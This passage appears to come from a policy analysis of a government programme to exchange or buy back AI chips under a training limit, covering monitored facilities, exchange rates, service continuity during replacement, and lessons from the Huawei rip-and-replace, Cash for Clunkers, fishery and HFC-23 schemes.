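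The Chip Security Act would require location checks for exported chips. Congress was still negotiating it in mid-November as part of the annual defence bill, according to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The version that a House committee passed in March allows up to a year for the checks to begin, while PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* describes a version that allows 180 days. That version also calls for a study within a year of further measures, including ways to verify what chips are computing. The government could make these measures compulsory up to two years after the study.

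The semiconductor industry's trade group called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia representatives privately told one of the bill's sponsors that the company could meet them. Location checks would help a buy-back find chips, but they would not stop an H100 in an approved building from training a model. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill must not be read as requiring kill switches or anything else that hinders a chip's operation.

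### Access to monitored chips and computing credits

Under the third option, the laboratory's staff would log in to chips in a monitored facility, either its own H100s or equivalent ones. Where a facility has room and power, this could start within weeks. The laboratory could still train moderate-sized models, which inference-only hardware would prevent. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft would require it to hand over all its training code and give inspectors supervised access to its data, which a hospital or drug company might refuse to do.

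How well this prevents large runs depends on how well inspectors can detect training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But the operators cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who disguise their work. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used five-second recordings of physical signals from chips running and training 17 models. Updating a model's parameters left a distinctive trace, and a single update could be visible even in the middle of inference.

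Inspectors could combine such tools with limits on links or numerical precision, and see whether anyone had tampered with the equipment. This makes a monitored facility the most reliable of the four options for now. But the owner would depend on both governments. In Astral Codex Ten's account of Plan A, the chips would eventually carry software that let either the United States or China stop them at any time.

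Cloud credits would require the least hardware. The government would give the laboratory a balance to spend with approved cloud companies, which would refuse to run large training jobs. At $2.95 an hour, renting 64 H100s for 70% of a year costs about $1.16 million, slightly more than the $1.12 million the laboratory would receive by selling its chips at $17,500 each. If rents fell 30% a year, three years of the same use would cost about $2.5 million. The laboratory would save about $770,000 in running costs over those three years, so it would need a credit of nearly $1.8 million to be no worse off.

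The government also has to choose a unit for the credits. According to Astral Codex Ten, the price of AI output falls by about 98% a year, so a credit in dollars could soon buy far more tokens than the owner had lost. But some of that fall comes from better models and chips, which the programme would restrict, and a shortage could push prices up. Credits for hours on a named type of chip would be safer for an owner who expects to keep doing the same work. The owner would still lose some privacy, and would need a right to change providers if one closed or gave other customers priority.

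### How many new chips for each old one

An exchange rate is the number of new chips an owner receives for each old one. The government calculates it by dividing what the old chip provides by what the new chip provides, measured in FLOP per second, tokens per second or money. The rate can differ severalfold depending on which measure the government uses.

Nvidia, for example, cut down the H20 to meet US export rules but left it well suited to inference. Tom's Hardware puts its AI performance at between a third and nearly a seventh of an H100's. But the H20 reads its memory slightly faster than the H100, and memory speed largely determines how quickly a chip generates tokens. The table assumes an H20 is worth $12,500.

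| What stays equal | H100 | H20 | H20s per H100 | H20s for the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per second, at 16 bits | 989 trillion | 148 trillion | 6.7 | 428 |
| Tokens per second, judged by memory speed | 3.35 TB per second | 4.0 TB per second | 0.84 | 54 |
| Money value | $17,500 | $12,500 | 1.4 | 90 |

If the exchange matched FLOP per second, the laboratory would get back all the arithmetic speed that the government wanted to remove. If it matched tokens per second, the laboratory would receive 54 chips, which could serve as many users as before with the arithmetic speed of only eight H100s. Those chips would still count as a covered cluster under the draft, because they have four times the memory it allows. If the exchange matched money value, the laboratory would receive two-thirds more chips than it needed to provide the same service.

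The figure of 54 applies only while a model is generating text. Before that, the chips process the user's whole prompt at once, and arithmetic speed matters more than memory speed. The laboratory would need about 240 H20s if its H100s spent half their time on each task. Owners would therefore have a reason to exaggerate how much of their work involved long documents. The government could set the rate using a standard test and records of each owner's work from before the announcement.

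Matching chips by tokens per second is best for an exchange intended to keep services running, with cash covering any remaining difference in value. The laboratory would give up 64 H100s worth $1.12 million and receive 54 H20s worth $675,000, plus $445,000 in cash.

### The Huawei and ZTE replacement programme

The United States has already run a large equipment exchange. In 2020, it began requiring telecoms carriers to remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which it considered a security risk. The Federal Communications Commission reimburses smaller carriers for the reasonable cost of removing the old equipment, destroying it and installing replacements. In setting payments, it compares the functions of the new and old equipment. In effect, carriers exchange equipment by function, much as chip owners would if the rate depended on tokens.

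The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) gives approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion, but Congress initially provided only $1.9 billion. The FCC divided this among the highest-priority carriers, covering about 40% of each one's costs, so many could start work but could not afford to finish.

Carriers had to keep customers connected in the meantime, so much of the old equipment stayed in use. By January 2024, only five participants had finished. Later that year, according to the news site techyes, the FCC's chairwoman wrote that almost 40% of participants could not finish without more money, and that several might have to shut down and leave some areas without service. In December 2024, Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion. RBR's *FCC Repays Big Treasury Loan Following Auction Success* reports that the FCC repaid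 the loan after a spectrum auction in June 2026.

Full funding helped but did not end the delays. Carriers had completed 13 of 126 projects by December 2025 and 53 by June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). The FCC extended the main 8 May deadline for 26 carriers shortly before it passed and for another four in June. In the latest reports, about 35% of carriers had trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17% six months earlier. Others lacked workers or permits, or had lost time to bad weather.

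The FCC appears to have controlled fraud well. It had received 57,743 claims and approved $1.49 billion by late May 2026, and it classed less than 0.1% of payments as improper. But this required officials to check invoices for thousands of different items. A fixed exchange rate for each chip model would need much less paperwork.

A chip programme should have its full budget before it sets a deadline. If money is short, it would do better to pay some owners in full than to pay everyone 40%, because a half-finished exchange leaves training-capable chips in use. Supply may be a bigger problem for chips than it was for telecoms equipment. Carriers replacing Huawei equipment could buy from competitors such as Ericsson and Nokia, which had their own products and factories, whereas most replacement accelerators would come from the same factories as the chips they replaced.

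### The supply of replacement chips

TSMC, for example, makes at least the main processors of both new TPUs. Inference chips do not necessarily need less high-bandwidth memory than training chips. The TPU 8i has a third more than the TPU 8t, and the laboratory's 54 H20s would contain 5,184 GB, slightly more than the 64 H100s they replaced. Little of the new chips' memory could come from the old ones, because high-bandwidth memory is hard to salvage.

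The Groq 3 avoids part of this problem because it needs no high-bandwidth memory, and 3DTested (2026) reports that Samsung makes the chip. But the best open models take up about 1 TB, so an owner would need 2,000 chips, or almost eight racks, just to store one. The GPUs that Nvidia pairs with these chips still use high-bandwidth memory.

The estimates of Nvidia's and its competitors' sales in 2026 imply that factories were making about 20 to 26 million H100-equivalents a year. Replacing all 40 million in use one for one would take their entire output for 18 months to two years. An exchange based on tokens might need fewer chips, but companies would also want extra chips to meet growing demand. The factories would have to stay open, and inspectors would have to check that they did not also make training chips. If a treaty halted production, as Krueger proposes, there would be no new inference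 chips to offer.

Replacing only the chips in small clusters would be much easier. It would take four to five weeks of chip output if those clusters hold 2 million H100-equivalents, or about a week if they hold 400,000. Many of their owners could accept credits or remote access instead of new chips, and large data centres could keep their existing chips, subject to inspection. A government could then reserve new hardware for owners who cannot send their data elsewhere.

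## Keeping AI services running during the exchange

Even if every owner eventually receives suitable replacement hardware, services can fail in the weeks between removing the old chips and starting up the new ones. A shortage would mean delays, refused requests or higher prices for customers. How severe it is depends mostly on how much spare capacity providers have. A limit on training would free some capacity, because AI companies use a large part of their chips for research.

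### What customers depend on

Demand for AI services varies over the day, and a provider needs enough chips for the busiest hour. Some providers did not have enough in 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that paying customers of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, were running into usage limits and outages, and that the company had capped use at peak hours.

A service slows down well before it stops. In the simplest model of a queue, with one server and requests arriving at random, the average response time is the processing time divided by the share of time the server is idle. If answers take two seconds to produce, they arrive after an average of 6.7 seconds when the server is busy 70% of the time, 20 seconds at 90% and 40 seconds at 95%. Large services do much better because a request can go to whichever of thousands of servers is free, but they also slow down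 sharply when they are nearly full. Distance matters less, since a signal takes about 70 milliseconds to travel from London to New York and back. Chips in one country can therefore cover a shortage in another if the law lets customers' data leave the country.

The remaining hardware also needs enough memory for the models people use. Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. Even at 4 bits per parameter, it takes up 1.4 TB, so holding it requires 18 H100s, five of Google's TPU 8i chips or 11 racks of Nvidia's Groq 3. A provider whose new chips were fast but short of memory would have to switch its customers to a smaller model.

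### How AI companies divide their capacity

The table shows what several AI companies spent on computing for research and training and on computing for inference.

| Company and period | Research and training | Inference | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $4–5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26–31% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | About 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
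| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | Under a third | Under 33% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

Only some of these figures come from company accounts. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, published theirs when they went public in January 2026. Anthropic's 2026 figures come from its share prospectus, as reported by Downing (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Epoch AI relied on press reports for OpenAI's 2024 spending and for Anthropic's 2025 figures, which it calls somewhat speculative. For 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's split at roughly even, while another Epoch AI analysis assumes that 40% went to inference.

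An even split between training and inference may not be a coincidence. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that developers should use similar amounts of computation for each if they can trade one for the other. A developer can train a small model for longer, so that it needs less computation to run, or train less and use more computation on each question. A training limit would remove the first option. Developers who wanted better answers would then have to use more computation on each one, so demand for inference could rise even if the number of users stayed the same.

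### How much capacity a training limit would free

A company that used half of its chips for inference could at most double the number of requests it serves by stopping all research and training. The limit would be two and a half times as many requests if it used 40% of its chips for inference, and three times as many if it used a third.

Epoch AI found that final training runs, which produce the models that companies release, account for only a small part of research computing at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of the rest goes on experiments, many of which may be too small for a training limit to cover. Suppose a company uses half of its chips for research and half for inference, and final runs take a fifth of the research half. A rule that stopped only the final runs would free 10% of the company's chips, enough to raise inference capacity by a fifth. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement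 would free much more, because it also restricts research.

Less of this capacity is available at peak hours than on average. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours, according to Axios' source, so some chips serve customers by day and train models at night. Suppose a company with 100 chips needs 60 for customers during the day and 30 at night, and trains models on the rest. Training uses 55 chips on average, but a ban would free only 40 during the day, when customers need them most.

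The freed chips would mostly be suitable for running AI services, since companies train and run models on the same accelerators. Software is a bigger obstacle. Anthropic can move work between Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips at several cloud companies, but needed years of investment to build the system for this, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. A smaller provider whose programs run only on Nvidia chips could not quickly use spare Google TPUs.

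The freed chips would also be concentrated in a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that five leading developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with OpenAI using the most, at 1.7 million. If each used 50–60% of its chips for research and training, halting that work completely would free 3.1 to 3.7 million H100-equivalents. At the same date, clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents held perhaps 1–5% of the world's stock, or 200,000 to 1 million. A programme that collected only these small clusters would therefore leave the world with more inference capacity than before. The difficulty would be giving the former owners access to it.

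The developers may not be free to offer that access. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, and the cloud companies that own them might take them back. Some of these companies also sell the developers' models from their own data centres, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer may not be able to reassign that capacity. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its suppliers, who also compete with it, could put their own needs first. A government relying on freed capacity would need contracts with the chips' owners before collecting any hardware.

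### A rolling replacement

Owners who cannot use someone else's chips have to replace their own in batches. Suppose a fraction b of the fleet is offline at any time, the new hardware delivers a fraction r of the old throughput (the number of tokens it can produce per second), and peak demand is a fraction p of the original capacity. After k batches, the new hardware supplies kbr. While the next batch is being swapped, the remaining old chips supply 1 − (k + 1)b. Total capacity is then

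kbr + 1 − (k + 1)b = 1 − b − kb(1 − r).

If r is below 1, each finished batch leaves the owner with slightly less capacity. The lowest point comes during the last batch, when all the old chips have gone and one batch of new ones is still missing. Capacity is then r(1 − b), so service holds if

r(1 − b) ≥ p, or b ≤ 1 − p/r.

If p = 0.7 and r = 0.8 (illustrative values), b can be at most 1 − 0.7/0.8 = 0.125, or an eighth of the fleet. If each batch takes 14 days, eight batches take 112 days, just inside the draft agreement's 120-day deadline for collecting chips.

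The university laboratory could follow this plan exactly, because its 64 H100s are in eight servers and it can swap one server at a time. Capacity would be 87.5% of the original during the first batch and fall by 2.5 percentage points with each batch, reaching 70% during the eighth before recovering to 80%. No server should leave until the previous replacement is working, because capacity would drop to 60% if two were missing at the end.

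Small changes in the inputs make a large difference:

| Peak demand (p) | New throughput (r) | Largest batch (b) | Batches needed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 25% | 4 | 56 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 22% | 5 | 70 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 12.5% | 8 | 112 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 6.7% | 15 | 210 |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 6.25% | 16 | 224 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | None | – | – |

A safety margin has the same effect as higher demand. If the laboratory wanted capacity to stay 10% above its peak demand of 0.7, p would be 0.77 and the replacement would take 27 batches, or more than a year.

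Better replacement hardware would ease the problem. If the exchange matched tokens per second, r would equal 1 and the lowest point would be 1 − b throughout. Recent chips have improved faster at inference than at arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents (programs that work through many steps on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. For a whole country, supply is more likely to be the limit, because replacing an eighth of 40 million H100-equivalents every fortnight, at r = 0.8, would take four to five times what factories produce.

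### How growing demand breaks the plan

The plan assumes that demand stays level for 112 days, which would be a sharp break from recent years. OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in the year to August 2026, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). If demand on a fleet tripled in a year, it would rise by 40% over the 112 days, from 0.7 to 0.98 of original capacity. Demand would exceed the available capacity on about day 45, during the fourth batch, and the finished fleet could not meet it either.

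Even demand growth of 20% a year would cause a shortage at the start of the seventh batch, on day 84. If each batch takes two weeks, no batch size would prevent a shortage. Smaller batches keep more chips running at any one time, but they also make the programme longer, which gives demand more time to grow.

So far, companies have kept up with demand by installing more chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. If a programme used those new chips to replace the ones it removed, this growth in capacity would stop.

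Stopping research first is the most effective remedy. Suppose halting training reduced the laboratory's peak use from 0.7 to 0.5 of its original capacity. The laboratory could then replace a quarter of its chips at a time and finish in 56 days. Even if demand kept tripling each year, it would reach only 0.592 by the end of the last batch, when capacity would be 0.6. The laboratory would then have about 100 days before demand passed 0.8 and more chips were needed. Demand might also grow more slowly if no better models came out, though nobody has measured how much of its growth depends on new models.

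### Six ways to protect services

| Measure | Effect | Who bears the main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring large sites in place | The chips stay in service | Government pays for inspectors, operators lose training |
| Replacing before removing | Lowest capacity is r, not r(1 − b) | Government buys chips early, owners find space and power |
| Reserve capacity | Rented chips fill the gap | Taxpayers, or customers if providers pay |
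| Priority for essential users | Hospitals and similar users get full service | All other customers |
| Smaller models | The same chips answer more requests | Customers with difficult tasks |
| Limits on heavy use | Peak demand falls | Large business customers |

Monitoring chips in place should come first, because most of them are in large data centres and none would have to be moved. Technicians would still need to take racks out of service to fit instruments or change the links. But if they worked on 5% of a site at a time and the chips ran at full speed afterwards, the site's capacity would not fall below 95%.

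Any owner with a little spare space and power can install replacements before removing the old chips. The laboratory would need space for a ninth server and about 11 kilowatts of extra power. Its capacity would then never fall below 80%, so it could tolerate a larger drop in throughput or a higher peak in demand. At national scale, a spare batch of 5 million H100-equivalents would need about 5 gigawatts, which few countries have available at short notice.

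The other four measures deal with a shortage that has already appeared. Suppose the laboratory cannot spare 112 days, so it replaces two servers at a time. It finishes in 56 days, but its capacity falls to 65% during the third batch and 60% during the fourth, below the peak demand of 70%. To fill the gap, it could rent four H100s for the third fortnight and seven for the fourth. At $2.95 an hour each, this would cost about $11,000.

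Reserve capacity costs more when everyone needs it at once. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, including $5.0 billion on short-term commitments, which it describes in its prospectus as significantly more expensive than its long-term contracts. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that computing rose from 48% to 58% of the company's revenue that quarter. A government could get a lower price by reserving capacity a year or more ahead, but would then have to pay for it even if the programme started late.

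Giving essential users priority only slightly reduces service for other customers. At the worst point in the example above, capacity is 60 units and demand is 70. If all customers shared the shortage equally, each would lose 14% of the service they wanted. If hospitals, emergency services and utilities needed 5 of the 70 units and received them in full, the others would lose 15%. Mobile networks in the United States already give emergency workers priority during congestion.

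Deciding who qualifies for priority is harder. A hospital often reaches a model through another company's software, so the provider may not know that a request comes from a hospital. The government could register such software and give it special access codes. Much of what hospitals do with AI can also wait. Sacra mentions insurance approvals and appeals over rejected claims, which are less urgent than reading an emergency scan. Giving priority to particular tasks would make more sense than giving it to every hospital request, and would also make it harder for other companies to claim that they are essential.

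Providers can save a lot of computing by moving work to smaller models. Sacra lists Anthropic's prices per million tokens of output as $10 for Sonnet 5.5, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1. If prices are proportional to the computing each model uses, a provider that had run everything on Fable could close the 14% gap by moving 18% of the work to Sonnet. Users with easy questions might not notice, but those with hard ones would get worse answers or have to try several times. Providers should prepare small models before the programme begins, because a limit on training could prevent them from making new ones.

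Limits on heavy use would affect far fewer people. About 11,900 customers provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026, and some 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. If spending reflects use, cutting the large customers' peak use by a fifth would reduce total demand by 15%. The same reduction from small customers would require cutting their use by more than half. Large customers can also delay some work until night, and providers already offer discounts for jobs that do not need an immediate answer. But a provider that limits use alone may lose customers. When Anthropic capped use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits. A government rule for all providers would prevent this and also protect the companies from antitrust claims.

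### Prices and small providers

The order of the government's steps affects customers' prices and the cost of the buy-back. Limiting training first would lower rents, but if the government removed chips while training continued, researchers and customers would compete for the remaining chips.

The largest developers could absorb a big increase in rents. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, and the computing that served its customers cost under $3 billion. If that cost doubled and the company passed on the whole increase, its prices would rise by 18% at most. Halting research would save the company more than the added cost.

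A small provider that runs open models has no research budget to cut. Sacra gives the example of Fireworks, an American company that offers Kimi K3 from servers in the United States and keeps none of its customers' data. Chips are probably the largest cost for such companies. If chips made up 70% of a provider's costs and chip rents doubled, it would have to raise its prices by about 70% to keep the same margin in dollars. Customers would then have a reason to move to the large developers, though many of them chose open models to avoid those developers' dominance.

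Monitoring would also cost small companies more per chip. If inspectors and instruments cost $500,000 a year per site, which is a guess, that is $50 per chip at a site with 10,000 H100s and $5,000 per chip at a site with 100. An H100 rented for 70% of the year at $2.95 an hour brings in about $18,000, so the smaller site would spend more than a quarter of its income on monitoring. Small providers could share a monitored facility, but its owner might be a cloud company that competes with them. A government that ordered providers to move could require the facility to charge everyone the same rates and prevent its owner from accessing customers' data. It could also pay for monitoring at small sites, which would be cheap because they hold so little of the total capacity.

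Owners with a single server cannot replace it in stages, so they need either the new machine before the old one leaves or computing credits for the days in between. Credits do not suit a clinic or law firm that has to keep its files on its own server, so it would need the new machine first.

People who run models on a home computer would notice little at first. The draft agreement exempts sets of up to 16 H100-equivalents, and a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 35 GB at 4 bits per parameter, which fits on two good gaming cards. But nobody could keep the largest open models entirely on accelerators outside a monitored facility. Kimi K3, for example, takes up 1.4 TB, and the draft's memory limit is 1,280 GB. Small owners would also have trouble replacing failed chips because, as Barnett describes the plan, only monitored data centres would receive new AI chips.

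### Should inference continue at all?

All these measures assume that governments want existing services to continue. The main argument for continuing them is political. OpenAI alone has around a billion weekly users, and a plan that took away their access would have many more opponents than one that only stopped the next model. Companies could also keep earning money from the models they have. Barnett points out that switching the chips off would end these economic benefits and make restraint much more costly.

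However, continued inference may make later restrictions harder. Barnett lists society's dependence on AI among the developments that could leave governments without the option of restraint, and considers this dependence difficult to reverse. If hospitals and companies spent ten more years building their routines around AI services, a government that then discovered a danger would find it harder to shut those services down.

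Critics can also object that chips kept for inference could soon return to training. At half of peak speed, the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 could repeat the largest training run of that year in four days. Removing the half that OpenAI used for research would extend this to only eight days. For the run to take a year, OpenAI could keep no more than about 19,000 H100s, or 2% of what it used for inference. A government therefore could not slow a return to training much by removing chips while keeping services at their present scale. It would have to rely on inference-only hardware, limits on the links between chips, or inspectors who could report that training had resumed.

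How serious this is depends on what rival governments could do in the time available. Engineers would need days or weeks to restore the links and set up a training run, and another run the size of those in 2025 might not produce anything dangerous. Destroying the chips would give governments years of warning, but fewer might sign an agreement that ended AI services.

The case for allowing inference is weakest if dangerous models already exist. Barnett would allow inference on existing systems because he does not consider them catastrophically dangerous. He also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to build dangerous successors. Such a model could speed up AI research through inference alone. If one existed, governments would have to detect forbidden work or ensure that chips ran only approved models, even on clusters of a few chips. Barnett thinks this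 could be prohibitively difficult and that it would be far easier never to train such models.

Current models may be closer to that line than his argument assumes. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling about every month. This shows that AI developers already use inference to build AI, though it doesn't measure how much faster their research goes. Sacra describes a use in biology, where about 950 Claude agents searched data for 21 hours in September 2026 and helped identify an unfamiliar enzyme system. Running a model for longer can also make it more capable, though Barnett notes that dangerous amounts of inference may need large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching.

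Tools for checking which model a chip runs are at an early stage. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that can prove cryptographically that an output came from a particular model without revealing the model's parameters. The company has no plans to use it in its services. Such a proof would cover only the outputs the operator chose to show, so inspectors would still have to account for the rest of the chip's time.

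A government could permit inference on a fixed list of models and leave out any it judged too useful for AI research or weapons. Customers of an excluded model would have to go back to an older one, which would often be cheaper to run. Access could also depend on the user. Anthropic already restricts Mythos 5.1 to approved programmes in cybersecurity and the life sciences. The company also sells that model as Fable 5.1, which has other safeguards. The government could enforce its list in monitored data centres, but not on home computers that already hold copies of the excluded models.

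## How the effect of a buy-back could be lost

A government could pay every seller, keep AI services running and still leave the world with almost as many training-capable chips as before. Some of the chips it bought would soon have gone out of use anyway, and some sellers would spend the money on new ones. Earlier buy-backs show how much of the effect can be lost in these ways, though none involved a product whose total stock was doubling in a year.

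### Net removal

The number of chips collected is easy to report, but it overstates what a programme achieves. A better measure is

net removal = S − A − R.

S is the number of chips surrendered, A is the number of those that would have gone out of use anyway by a chosen date, and R is the number of new chips that people buy only because of the programme. All three are in H100-equivalents.

Suppose the university laboratory sells its 64 H100s for $1.12 million. Sixteen of them would have worn out within two years, and the laboratory spends part of the money on new chips equal to 24 H100s. After two years, the buy-back has removed a net 64 − 16 − 24 = 24 H100s. The government paid $17,500 for each chip it bought, which works out to about $46,700 for each chip removed on net.

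Net removal depends on the date at which it is measured. If only four of the chips would have worn out in the first year anyway, net removal after one year is 36. A government should therefore choose the date before the programme starts, or it will be tempted to pick the one that makes the result look best.

Officials can count S, but they have to estimate A and R, because nobody can observe what owners would have done without the programme. The usual method is to compare people who could take part with similar people who could not.

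### Chips that would have gone anyway

Economists did this for the US car scrappage programme of 2009, known as Cash for Clunkers. For about a month that summer, the government paid $3,500 or $4,500 towards a new car if the buyer scrapped an old one rated at 18 miles per gallon or less. Buyers used the scheme about 678,000 times, and it cost $2.85 billion. Its main purpose was to help carmakers through a recession.

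*Cash for Corollas* (Hoekstra, Puller and West, 2017) compared Texas households whose old car was rated at 18 miles per gallon with those whose car was rated at 19. The two groups were otherwise much alike, but only the first qualified for the trade-in payment. Nearly 60% of the households that used the scheme would have bought a new car in the same two months without it. Eight months after the scheme ended, the two groups were equally likely to have bought a new car.

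*The Effects of Fiscal Stimulus* (Mian and Sufi, 2010) compared 957 American cities with different numbers of eligible old cars. It found that the programme caused about 360,000 extra purchases, but sales then fell in the cities that had gained most, and the effect had almost vanished seven months later. The table adds a later version of this study and two other studies, as Hoekstra and colleagues report them.

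| What the researchers compared | Share who would have bought anyway | Time until the extra sales were cancelled out |
|---|---|---|
| Texas households just inside and outside the limit | Nearly 60% | 8 months |
| Cities with many and few eligible cars | 55% | 7–10 months |
| The United States and Canada | 45% | 6 months |
| Eligible and ineligible vehicles | 33% | 7 months |

These studies measured purchases of new cars, but someone buying back chips cares more about the old machines. There is less evidence about old cars, but it is similar. *How Targeted Vehicle Scrappage Subsidies Can Reduce Pollution Effectively* argues that owners would probably have scrapped many of the cars within a few years anyway, and that owners drive a car little in its last years. *Clunkers or Junkers*, a study of a long-running Californian programme, found that the programme kept attracting cars with little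 useful life left and achieved less per dollar over time.

Unlike a scrapped car, an H100 that one owner retires usually goes to another, who can also train models with it. A should therefore include only chips that nobody would have used again. This helps a buy-back, because it makes A smaller than the number of chips that owners were about to replace.

A voluntary programme could lose much of its effect by buying chips that are near the end of their lives. The world's stock roughly doubled in 2026, to about 40 million H100-equivalents. If it also doubled in each of the three years before, about 2.5 million H100-equivalents are more than four years old. A government that could afford one million could spend its whole budget on these older chips. Paying in proportion to computing capacity would keep many of them out for now, because an A100 sells for more than its capacity would earn at the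 H100 price. But owners would find the offer attractive as each chip neared the end of its life, when buying it achieves least.

The car programme accepted only working cars that the same owner had insured and registered for a year. A chip programme could require usage logs showing that each chip had worked for most of the past year, and pay less for chips with less life left. It would pay only the reduced price for certified destruction for chips about to fail.

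A result from Texas is encouraging for trade-ins. The new car had to be fuel-efficient, which led people to choose cars that cost $7,600 less on average, often small models such as the Toyota Corolla. This requirement influenced which car people chose, even though the payment had little effect on whether they bought one. A government that required replacement hardware to be inference-only might likewise influence what owners buy, even if they were about to upgrade anyway.

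### Sellers who buy again

Fishing programmes provide the best evidence on sellers who return. GAO's *Commercial Fisheries* (2000) examined three American buy-backs, including one in New England that spent $24.4 million on 79 boats. Those boats had caught 19% of the region's groundfish, species such as cod and haddock that live near the sea floor.

Fishing capacity soon began to return. Nine of the 54 sellers GAO interviewed had used the money to buy another boat and gone back to the same fishery. By 1998, eight of these boats were landing 1.5 million pounds of groundfish a year, nearly twice what they had caught under their previous owners. Another nine sellers fished mainly for lobster, which was also overfished.

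A bigger threat came from boats that had never been part of the programme. The government had bought only 79 of 1,763 fishing permits, and hundreds of the others were unused. After the buy-back, 62 inactive boats started fishing. Judged by their size and engine power, they had more than two-thirds of the capacity that the government had removed. They caught much less than that capacity would suggest, and by 1998 they and the returning sellers had together cancelled about 15% of the reduction. The programme had therefore kept most of its effect, but the newly active boats could still undo much of it by fishing more.

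The laboratory could return in the same way, by spending its $1.12 million on new chips. At about $20,000 to $27,000 per H100-equivalent, the money would replace 41 to 56 of the 64 it gave up. Idle chips resemble the unused permits. Companies had about 4 million H100-equivalents not yet in operation at the end of 2025, and they would have more reason to install them if a buy-back made computing scarcer and raised rental prices.

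A government could make sellers promise not to buy training-capable chips for several years, but a seller could still buy them through a subsidiary, and the promise would not bind anyone else. The Bering Sea programme avoided this problem. In 1998, Congress paid for the removal of nine of the 30 large trawlers that caught pollock there and barred additional ones from entering, and the capacity did not come back. The equivalent for chips would be to require every owner to hold a licence, and to cancel the seller's licence when the government buys the hardware.

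The same law encouraged the remaining trawler owners to form a cooperative that guaranteed each a share of the catch. They no longer had to race one another for fish, and they withdrew four more boats on their own. AI companies are in a similar race, since each buys chips partly because its rivals do. If a buy-back left that race going, every seller would have a reason to replace the chips it had sold. A limit on training that applied to all the companies might reduce their orders without any payment.

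### Payment that stimulates production

In one notorious case, payments meant to remove HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, encouraged its production. Factories produce the gas as a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant. Under the United Nations' Clean Development Mechanism, factories in developing countries could earn credits by destroying HFC-23 and sell the credits to polluters in richer countries.

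*The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) reports that each tonne of HFC-23 destroyed earned 11,700 credits. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* puts the cost of destruction at less than €1 per credit and the peak price of a credit, in 2008, at over €24. At that price, a factory could spend less than €11,700 on destroying a tonne of the waste gas and sell the credits for about €280,000.

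Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it. Their total refrigerant output also seemed to depend mainly on the scheme's rules. Regulators had used past production to limit how much refrigerant could count towards credits. But Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group, pointed out in its *AM0001 Revision request* (2010) that yearly output very often just matched or exceeded the limit. Two factories had produced less than their limit for several years, so they had room to raise output purely for the credits.

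The results were worse under a related scheme with weaker supervision. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* describes three large Russian projects in that scheme that dropped their safeguards in 2011 and then raised gas production to unprecedented levels.

Munnings and colleagues dispute the usual conclusion that the scheme increased emissions. They studied 12 projects in China and Mexico and accept that there were perverse incentives, since some credits rewarded gas that factories would not otherwise have made. However, cautious rules also denied credits for some real reductions, and Munnings and colleagues find it likely that the two errors nearly cancelled out.

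A chip buy-back would create the same incentive if it paid more for a chip than the chip cost to make. Companies that design their own accelerators would be best placed to exploit this, because they pay the manufacturer's price rather than the retail price. If such a company could make the equivalent of one H100 for $8,000 (an invented figure) and sell it to the government for $17,500, it would gain $9,500 on each sale.

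The remedy is easier for chips than for gas. Regulators could only limit quantities of HFC-23, because one tonne looks like any other, and factories produced up to the limit. Chips have serial numbers, so the government can enforce a cut-off date by paying only for chips on a closed list. An agreement between countries could also copy the cautious accounting, for example by crediting a country with six removed chips for every ten its owners surrendered. The country would then have to collect more chips to meet its target, which would make up for some of the leakage.

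### Prices driven up by the buyer

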